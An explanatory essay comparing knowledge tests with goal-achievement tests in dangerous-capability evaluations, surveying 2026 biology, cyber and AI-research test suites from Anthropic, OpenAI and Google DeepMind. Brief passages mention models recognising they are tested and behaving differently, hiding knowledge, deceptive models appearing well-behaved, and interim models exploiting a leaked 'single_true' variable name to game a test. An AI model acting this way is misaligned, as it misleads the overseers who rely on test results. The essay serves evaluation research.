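# Should dangerous-capability evaluations measure what an AI model knows or what it can achieve?

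## What are the two kinds of test, and what is each meant to show?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and often again afterwards. Some governments also run their own. The tests come in two broad kinds. A knowledge test measures whether the model's answers or predictions about some part of the world are correct. A goal-achievement test measures whether the model, or a person using it, reaches a stated goal.

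The name "dangerous-capability evaluation" goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Training can give general-purpose models harmful abilities that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so the paper argues that developers have to test for them. It focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposes that the results should inform whether to go ahead with a training run, whether and how to release the model, how tightly to secure it and what to tell outsiders. Its cautious rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions.

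### From threat model to safeguards

An evaluation of this sort needs a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI model adds. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses this requirement to distinguish evaluations from ordinary benchmarks. An evaluator starts from what could go wrong and works back to a test, instead of starting from what is easy to measure.

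Evaluators need to work back from a specific harm because many impressive skills bring nobody closer to one. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls an ability dangerous when it eases a constraint that would otherwise hold an actor back on a plausible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment very well may not meet this criterion, because the actor would still need centrifuges. The evaluator therefore has to state the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model removes.

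A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe these policies as if-then commitments. If a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using a weapon of mass harm, then the developer adds security, release controls and live monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) is an early example, which the company has since rewritten several times. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, reaching the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons commits Anthropic to automatic filters on the model, limits on access and tighter security. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat model better.

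In biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sees agreement forming around a threshold of "non-expert uplift". Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model over what they can do with other tools, such as the internet. A model crosses this threshold when its specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or instruction meaningfully cuts the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker would need. A developer can't tell from this definition which kind of test to run, because it covers both what the model knows and can explain and what somebody manages to do as a result. In practice, biology testing has leaned towards knowledge. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, a set of research tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, object that the vast majority of biology benchmarks miss the complexity of research, with questions that are typically narrow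 and purely about knowledge.

### One flask of cells, tested twice

In a knowledge test about a harmless task, such as growing human cells in a flask, testers might ask a model why cells that looked healthy on Friday are in yellow, cloudy liquid on Monday. Bacteria have probably got in, and their acid has turned the dye in the liquid yellow. The testers compare the model's answer with an expert's, and the whole process takes seconds.

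A goal-achievement test on the same subject provides a flask of cells and sets a goal, such as having nine in ten cells alive after four weeks. On day 28, somebody counts them. The exact number matters because a valid capability test, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), needs a clearly specified target, conditions that are necessary and sufficient for success, and a stable environment. "Keep the cells healthy" would be too vague to meet the first requirement.

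A right answer to the question about the yellow liquid shows that the model holds the information and that a user who asks can get it. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so testers can use them to compare many models. A living culture on day 28 shows much more, because somebody or something also fed the cells on time, noticed trouble early and recovered from the mistakes that happen in any month of laboratory work. If the culture dies, the count alone doesn't show which step failed or how badly. *Log analysis* gives a similar example from programming, where an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

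Knowledge scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that strong reasoning doesn't show that a model can reliably plan, use tools or carry out tasks. But several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow, so a middling score on a knowledge test is weak reassurance.

Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities without separating what a model knows from what it can achieve. Their political strategy entry includes high scores in forecasting competitions, which is knowledge, while their self-proliferation entry includes earning money and using it to run other AI systems, which is achievement. The weapons entry covers both helping to build a weapon and giving workable instructions. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to separating the two in its taxonomy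 of biological tests, which distinguishes tests of whether a system can carry out steps by itself from tests of whether it knows how.

### The steps in between

Several kinds of test lie between the quiz and the flask. The table follows the same cell culture through all of them.

| Step | The task | What the testers score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | Give the temperature at which human cells grow | Match with the known answer |
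| Troubleshooting | Explain the yellow, cloudy liquid | Match with an expert's diagnosis |
| Prediction of unseen results | Say how many cells a new mixture of nutrients will yield | Match with an experiment the model has not seen |
| Task in simulation | Run a virtual incubator for a virtual month | State of the simulated culture |
| Task in a real environment | Control a robot that feeds living cells | Living cells at the end |
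| A person with the model's help | Advise a novice who does the work | Difference from novices without the model |

Troubleshooting takes more than knowing facts. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, an account by the laboratory-software company Benchling of its own benchmark, gives the example of a textbook that explains how a gene-editing method works but can't teach anyone what to do when the cells die partway through. Part of what the textbook lacks is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing or watching. The Frontier Model Forum says a knowledge test can probe the tacit knowledge needed for troubleshooting. That may be true, but written questions can test only the part of the skill that some expert has managed to write down.

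Prediction is the most demanding task that still counts as a knowledge test. *SciPredict AI Research Scientist* tests models on predicting the outcomes of experiments in three formats: choosing among plausible outcomes, describing the outcome freely, and giving a number or range. The testers consider the numerical format the hardest. If the result is new to the model, recall won't help much, and the model needs something like a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what follows from its actions. How closely good prediction is linked to successful action is partly a mathematical question.

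Tests that use simulation are agentic, meaning that the model takes many actions with tools and responds to their results. *PACE* (2026) contrasts agentic tasks with older question-and-answer benchmarks because they require the model to work for longer and recover from its own errors, and require testers to build an environment for it. Faults in that environment, or in the software that connects the model to its tools, can shift the score. Simulated biology laboratories already exist, and *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) mentions two that researchers use to train and test robot-control models. A simulated experiment includes only the problems that its programmers anticipated.

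Oikawa and colleagues tested an OpenAI coding agent at real laboratory benches. They gave it a robot arm, cameras, fifteen recorded demonstrations per task and one-line instructions such as "Open the incubator door." The agent lifted the lid off a dish. It also took the cap off a bottle in two laboratories, though in one of them its first successful grip came after 49 minutes and three failed attempts. It opened the incubator door in one laboratory. In the other, the model very likely knew how a door opens, but the agent couldn't line up the arm reliably and stopped before touching the door.

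AI systems with more elaborate equipment can already keep cells alive. In *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system directed by language and vision models grew cells and moved them to fresh dishes on its own, and the cells survived at least as well as under manual care. In *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a successor system chose the conditions for growing miniature retinas, using the measured results of each round to guide the next. The mean score, which measured how closely photographs of the cultures resembled successful ones, rose from 0.435 to 0.752 to 0.923 over three rounds. People still oversaw preparation, handovers and recovery from faults.

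*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that automated laboratories are older than language models and depend on far more than a language model. A result at this step measures the model and the laboratory together, so it is relevant to a threat only if the actor in the threat model has a similar setup.

In the last step, a person does the physical work. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 68.8% of novices with a model succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. This step comes last because it is closest to the harm in many threat models. It needn't be the hardest for the model, since a model that can't do physical lab work may still coach someone who can. Studies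 with people can also fail to measure the final outcome. CSIS notes that one study, in which novices wrote a laboratory protocol and experts graded it, provides evidence about writing protocols but doesn't establish whether novices could carry out production.

### What a score depends on

At every step, the score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step prompting, though it thought a large underestimate was unlikely.

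The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* proposes testing a model's maximum ability before safeguards are added, with the kind of help that is realistic under the threat model. For example, someone who steals a model but has little computing power can't retrain it much, so tests for that threat shouldn't assume unlimited retraining. Even then, Grey and Segerie observe, a test can prove that an ability is present but never that it is absent.

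Testers often compare a model's score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. CSIS reports that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that leading models scored above the expert baseline on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Such high scores lead to saturation, where a test no longer distinguishes between models because they all score so high. Bengio and colleagues describe a further problem called evaluation awareness, in which models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

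### Whose success, and whose understanding?

Tests of what a model achieves alone and tests of what a user achieves with it measure different things, and neither can replace the other. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), developers' policies largely require an uplift study to show that non-experts, with expert-level instruction from the model, could reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and that the effect is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A test of the model alone can't show that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support and because different research communities use it for different questions.

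A second confusion is between what a model can do and what it tends to do, its propensity. Shevlane and colleagues built their scheme on this distinction: alongside dangerous-capability evaluations they wanted alignment evaluations, which look for tendencies such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard curve from educational testing:

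P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises it. But too much of a propensity can spoil the result as surely as too little. The researchers therefore multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product to give a hill-shaped curve with a peak of 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle bet is worth the most on average ($15), and a model that is too timid or too reckless will not choose it.

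Across six model families, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They deliberately induced mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so their figures provide little evidence about weapons or hacking. Considering both capability and propensity probably improves predictions in those areas too.

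A model can fail either kind of test despite having the knowledge to pass. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal, and a model with little of it might let the culture die on day 20 despite knowing how to save it. On a quiz, a wrong answer could mean that the model doesn't know the right one or that it is hiding what it knows, because truthfulness, as Grey and Segerie note, requires both knowledge and honesty.

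In 2023 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed "understanding-based" evaluations, which test whether developers can explain what sort of model they trained and why they got it, rather than what the model knows. Hubinger was fairly content to measure capabilities by behaviour, because a model that hid an ability would have to resist being trained directly on the task, which is difficult. Looking well-behaved is much easier, since a deceptive model only has to act as a good one would, and nothing in the training pushes against that. Hubinger therefore wanted to couple the two kinds of evaluation, so that developers would have to understand a model better the more capable it proved to be. However, Hubinger acknowledged that it was very unclear how a developer could prove such understanding.

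## What do the leading developers' suites measure in 2026?

With each major model, Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a document that describes their tests and their conclusions about risk. In biology, the thresholds in these documents describe what people or models accomplish, but most of the scored tests check answers, predictions or designs on paper. In computer security, the tests match the thresholds much more closely.

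### Thresholds worded as achievements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Anthropic judged Mythos, the less restricted version, against the thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage and then deploy it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one.

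Anthropic defines CB-2 by what the team could accomplish, although much of the expertise a specialist brings to a team is knowledge. A model trained on everything the specialist has read wouldn't qualify if it couldn't identify which of the team's plans to drop.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole cycle of engineering and producing a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

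OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in computer security. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working code that exploits them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Google DeepMind words its thresholds in a similar way. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the weapons threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model reaches one of the AI research thresholds if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's AI research threshold is similar. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace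 all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold.

No model could cross any of these lines just by answering questions well. In biology, developers still rely on questions because nobody can responsibly run the direct test, so they need proxies, and which proxy they choose matters a great deal.

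### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The best-known proxy is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Many of the questions include an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and lists statements about it. The model must select every true statement and no false ones, and it gets no partial credit.

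Under this scoring rule, expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, although they had the internet and answered questions matched to their own specialities. They may have known a good deal more than that score suggests. If a question has five statements and a person judges each one independently with a 74% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time.

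Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, which on the same assumptions corresponds to judging about 90% of individual statements correctly. The gap between 90% and 74% is still large, but less dramatic than a score more than twice that of specialists.

Small differences between models on the VCT mean very little. On Anthropic's previous version of the test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and the older Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic recently updated the software to suit newer models, and the change reversed the order of the two, with Mythos 5 scoring 0.59 and Opus 5 scoring 0.55. Anthropic doesn't treat these differences as meaningful.

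OpenAI's models get similar scores. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61% on both the VCT and a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Scoring about the same on both is some evidence that the model isn't relying on quirks in how the questions were written. SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer, so the score measures what the model knows. A member of the public using it with the safeguards on would get fewer correct answers.

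The VCT tests knowledge of troubleshooting, so it can't show whether someone at the bench who receives the right diagnosis can act on it.

### Anthropic's other automated tests

Anthropic ran two further kinds of automated test for CB-1. One consists of long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which the model works as an agent to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. These are goal-achievement tests in form, since the model has to complete a long piece of work, but it produces only a design, and no laboratory checks whether that design would work.

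The DNA synthesis screening test has the same limitation, with worse consequences. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. The test measures whether a model can design fragments that would pass this screening and also assemble into a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten target pathogens, while Anthropic set ten out of ten as its mark for even "low concern".

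That offers little reassurance because the grading may be unreliable. Anthropic says the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never produce a functioning virus. The company plans to drop the test because the results may not be a meaningful indication of whether a design is biologically viable. A test can therefore score a model on reaching a goal without measuring whether the model reached it, because the score depends on the grader's criteria.

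For CB-2, Anthropic used two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs delivery vehicles for gene therapy. Both rely on unpublished data, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

One automated test in Anthropic's biology portfolio gives the model a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment. The model isn't told what the experiment measured. It has to work out how sequence relates to score, predict the scores of new sequences, and then design sequences that score as high as possible. The prediction task tests knowledge and the design task tests goal achievement, and no other automated test in the portfolio covers both with the same material. Because the model doesn't know what the scores measure, knowing facts about biology helps it less than being able to infer patterns from data.

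Since 2018, Dyno has given this challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The models got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and Anthropic ran each model eight times. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on both halves of the challenge, and its average on prediction was also above the 90th. In one of its eight runs, it predicted better than the best human participant.

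These results deserve somewhat less weight because a short time limit favours whoever works fastest. Anthropic also ran a longer version that gave models 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas previous models had gained little or nothing on overall prediction. That may be the more worrying result, since real design work consists largely of learning from earlier rounds. It can't be compared with human performance, though, because the human participants never saw anyone else's attempts.

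In the other Dyno test, the model only makes predictions. It receives 1,000 modified versions of the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and gives the probability that each one will assemble properly. It can't revise its answers after submitting them. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failing one. Anthropic's mark to beat is the score from a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available model trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5.1 beat that mark by reasoning alone, without training data or a protein model. No human has taken this test.

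### What decided Anthropic's judgments

Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than they are, so Anthropic didn't really have to decide whether to treat it the same way. The automated results only supported the view that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic also says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. This is sensible, but it means that test results now have little effect on decisions about known weapons.

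Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's marks on both automated tests for the CB-2 threshold, though on the RNA test it passed only the lower of two marks. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of the threshold. The company calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a judgment about models of this class. A model that couldn't predict what a sequence does would be unlikely to replace a specialist in designing something new, so failing the tests would be informative, but passing them doesn't settle whether a model could do so.

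Anthropic settled the question with exercises in which people worked with the model, including red teaming, where experts try to get dangerous help from it. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it went along with weak plans until somebody challenged it. It also occasionally misstated the findings of published papers, and it presented guesses as firm figures. Most of these are failures of judgment, which a test of right answers could easily miss.

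There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, the exercises generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in that version and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Second, in one exercise, on defending crops from a hypothetical engineered disease, graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of generalist biologists with AI help from those of specialist teams. The AI seems to have substituted for scarce expertise there, at least in the written plans.

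When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it already described its CB-2 judgment as "much less clear" than for previous models, and it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It therefore gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 broader biology safeguards than its weaker models have, but did not declare that either had crossed CB-2.

### OpenAI tests troubleshooting for High and prediction for Critical

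OpenAI's biology suite leans further towards knowledge. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, lists eight biology tests, all of which are knowledge tests by the definitions used here. Four cover protocols, troubleshooting and biological risk knowledge, and the other four test how well the model predicts experimental results.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures that they had personally used in the laboratory. They had to change several steps significantly in any procedure that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, 156 in all, by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the resulting failure. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the reference score. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September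 2026, scored 48.4%.

Adjusting for refusals raises Astra's score to 63.5%. If the adjustment simply drops the questions Astra refused, then Astra refused nearly a quarter of the benchmark's questions. The higher figure is the better measure of what the model knows, though OpenAI thinks the benchmark may be close to saturation.

Scores like these don't show whether a novice would succeed, as OpenAI has acknowledged. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which is its definition of High capability. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High.

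For the Critical level, OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tests based on laboratory measurements, and Astra missed the mark on all of them.

| What the model predicts | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's mark | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a harmless virus package well | 0.528 | 0.600 | Agreement between predicted and true rankings |
| How single changes affect a human protein, SHP2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Share of the variation in results that the model predicts |
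| How well bat coronavirus proteins enter cells with different mammals' receptors | 0.42 | 0.75 | Composite score |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together | 13.13 | 9.40 | Error, so lower is better |

The test in the fourth row uses data from an experiment in which academic researchers let engineered plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry) and viruses that infect bacteria evolve together for 30 days, and sequenced them daily. At each step, the model sees the results so far and assigns probabilities to all the mutations that might come next. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the mutations that appeared. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over the mutations, a gap of 3.73 means that Astra gave the true outcomes about one fortieth of the probability that the mark requires. Astra is far from the mark on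 this test but fairly near it on the viral shells.

None of the four experiments is a weapons task. The coronavirus experiment, for example, used existing proteins on particles that couldn't reproduce. OpenAI treats the tests as proxies, and says a low score on the SHP2 test may indicate limited Critical capabilities because the task is much more constrained than open-ended design. This is the same logic as Anthropic's "necessary but not sufficient", but Astra failed the necessary part, so OpenAI had much less need than Anthropic to base its decision on human exercises.

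The argument depends on where the marks are set, and OpenAI says that three of the four were difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts and held internal discussions, and it expects to change both the methods and the marks. The viral shell test shows how much developers can differ on where to set a mark. Anthropic and OpenAI both use versions from Dyno Therapeutics and compare their models with ESM-2. Anthropic counts a model as notable if it beats ESM-2, while OpenAI's mark is roughly twice the 0.288 that ESM-2 scores on OpenAI's version. Astra also beat ESM-2 comfortably, yet it counts as below the threshold. The two versions differ in their data and scoring, so the scores can't be compared directly. Still, one developer reports a pass and the other a fail largely because they set different marks.

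The summer 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers. One of its reviewers complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that connects a test to the risk. In their 2026 cards, both developers now explain why each prediction test might matter, but neither shows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its score rises from, say, 0.53 to 0.60.

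### A goal test that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had earlier tested for the Critical level with a design task. The model wrote DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins, and it had to beat Ledidi, a free design program, 90% of the time. Astra won 11.3% of the comparisons.

This task seems closer to achievement than any of the four prediction tests, because the model has to produce something that works, but success was only simulated. Nobody made the DNA, and another AI system, BPNet, estimated how well each sequence would bind. A model could therefore raise its score by learning BPNet's mistakes. OpenAI retired the task and moved its effort to knowledge tests with real laboratory data. It probably learned more from these than from the goal-achievement test, because a correct prediction about a real experiment is better evidence than success in a simulation that may be wrong.

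Knowledge tests can also fail by leaking information about the answer. OpenAI retired another task, in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that there was only one, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". Astra still scored 0% on the task.

SecureBio's outside tests fill part of the gap in OpenAI's suite. SecureBio separates knowledge benchmarks from agentic ones. In ReproBAIT, an agent reads published papers and rebuilds the biological AI tools they describe. A helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. ReproBAIT measures achievement because it scores how well the rebuilt tools perform. But the work happens entirely on a computer, and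 none of OpenAI's biology thresholds refers to rebuilding software.

SecureBio's results also show that knowledge and achievement can change in opposite directions from one model to another. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%), but better on ReproBAIT, which tests agentic work. Two models are far too few to establish a pattern, but anyone who looked only at the specialised questions would have wrongly expected Astra to do worse at the agentic work.

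### Computer security and AI research

In computer security, OpenAI can test something close to what its threshold describes. A model attacks real software in an isolated environment, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI's automated cyber tests for Astra are therefore largely goal-achievement tests. OpenAI combined them with attacks by experts on hardened targets. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for them. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. This conclusion required little inference from the evidence, because finding and exploiting such flaws is most of what the threshold requires.

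Anthropic reports goal-achievement tests for security too, including finding flaws and writing exploits. It puts them in a separate chapter of its system card, outside the evaluations it runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic has nearly stopped using tests to judge whether a model has reached its AI research threshold. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of its automated research tasks, and it didn't run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on what happened when its staff used the model in their daily work. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This evidence is hard to improve on in principle, because it concerns what the model achieves in the setting the threshold describes. But outsiders can't check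 it, and Anthropic removed many of the underlying measures from the public version of its August report.

### The cards from November

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's ratings of Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, a first for a publicly released OpenAI model. The 2025 framework describes High self-improvement capability by its effect on people's work, equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In biology, Mowshowitz saw slightly lower results on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level ones, and doubted, though not confidently, that the model deserved a Critical rating.

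The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separate tests that inform a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This is useful because OpenAI is now trying kinds of test that it doesn't yet know how to interpret. Turner (2026) highlights several in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new computational methods, and OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately.

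The most relevant new test simulates a laboratory. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and it received no guidance once a run had started. Of the biology tests in OpenAI's suite, this one comes closest to the part of the Critical threshold about working without human intervention. But Turner quotes OpenAI as saying it hasn't yet determined what result would be concerning, so even an excellent result wouldn't have crossed a set limit.

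OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without biological safeguards would produce dangerous ideas from minimal prompts. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. Anthropic's reviewers had concluded almost the same about Mythos 5.1. Yet both companies' models scored far above the expert baseline on virology questions.

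Anthropic updated its models in the same month. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, in which the public version has strong biology and security safeguards and organisations can apply for access to a less restricted version.

Google's most detailed public reasoning on weapons dates from November 2025, when it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the weapons threshold. The model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information, but its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to help the relevant actors significantly. Google used this judgment about the quality of information to answer a question about additional harm.

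### The suites side by side

The table sorts each developer's tests by what they score. "On paper" marks a goal-achievement test whose product nobody built or tried out.

| Developer and threshold | Knowledge tests | Goal-achievement tests | Judgment and deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1), Mythos 5.1 | Virology Capabilities Test | Long-form virology and DNA screening, both on paper | Treated as crossed, as a precaution carried over from earlier models |
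| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2), Mythos 5.1 | RNA prediction, viral shell prediction | RNA design; exercises with people, on paper | Not crossed, because of weaknesses that people found while working with the model |
| Anthropic, AI research, Mythos 5.1 | None that counted | Daily use by staff, pace of the company's progress | Not crossed, mainly because of daily use |
| OpenAI, biology at High, GPT-5 onwards | Troubleshooting, protocols, virology, biological risk | SecureBio's agentic tasks, on a computer | Treated as High, at first as a precaution |
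| OpenAI, biology at Critical, GPT-6 Astra | Four predictions of laboratory results | A DNA design task, now retired | Below the mark on all four predictions |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity at Critical, GPT-6 Astra | None that counted | Exploit benchmarks, expert-led attacks on real software | Crossed, on the benchmarks and the expert-led attacks together |
| Google DeepMind, weapons, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Quality of the model's information and instructions | None that decided the matter | Not crossed, because the instructions were too incomplete |

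## Does achieving goals require understanding, and does understanding bring achievement?

Developers who use knowledge tests to judge whether an AI system has crossed an achievement threshold assume that knowledge and achievement go together. Researchers have proved part of this assumption by showing that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an accurate model of its surroundings. But the converse doesn't hold, because a system can predict the world very well and still achieve nothing in it.

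### Prediction and steering, measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI is lethally dangerous. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which means anticipating what will happen, and steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, gives the stock market as an example of a good predictor in a narrow field and the chess program Stockfish as an example of a good steerer. Knowledge tests mostly measure prediction, and goal-achievement tests mostly measure steering.

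Predictions are hard to score well because a simple scoring rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks a cell culture has an 80% chance of surviving, and testers award points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the true outcome. The forecaster would expect to average 0.80 points by claiming 100%, but only 0.68 by honestly reporting 80%.

A logarithmic rule fixes this. The forecaster's penalty, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecaster who believes the cells have an 80% chance of living, and says so, gets a penalty of 0.32 bits if they live and 2.32 bits if they die, or 0.72 bits on average. Claiming 99% instead raises the average penalty to 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit for saying 50%. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithmic rule gives the same total penalty whether testers ask one combined question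 or several separate ones. OpenAI's test on evolving bacterial viruses uses a rule of this kind.

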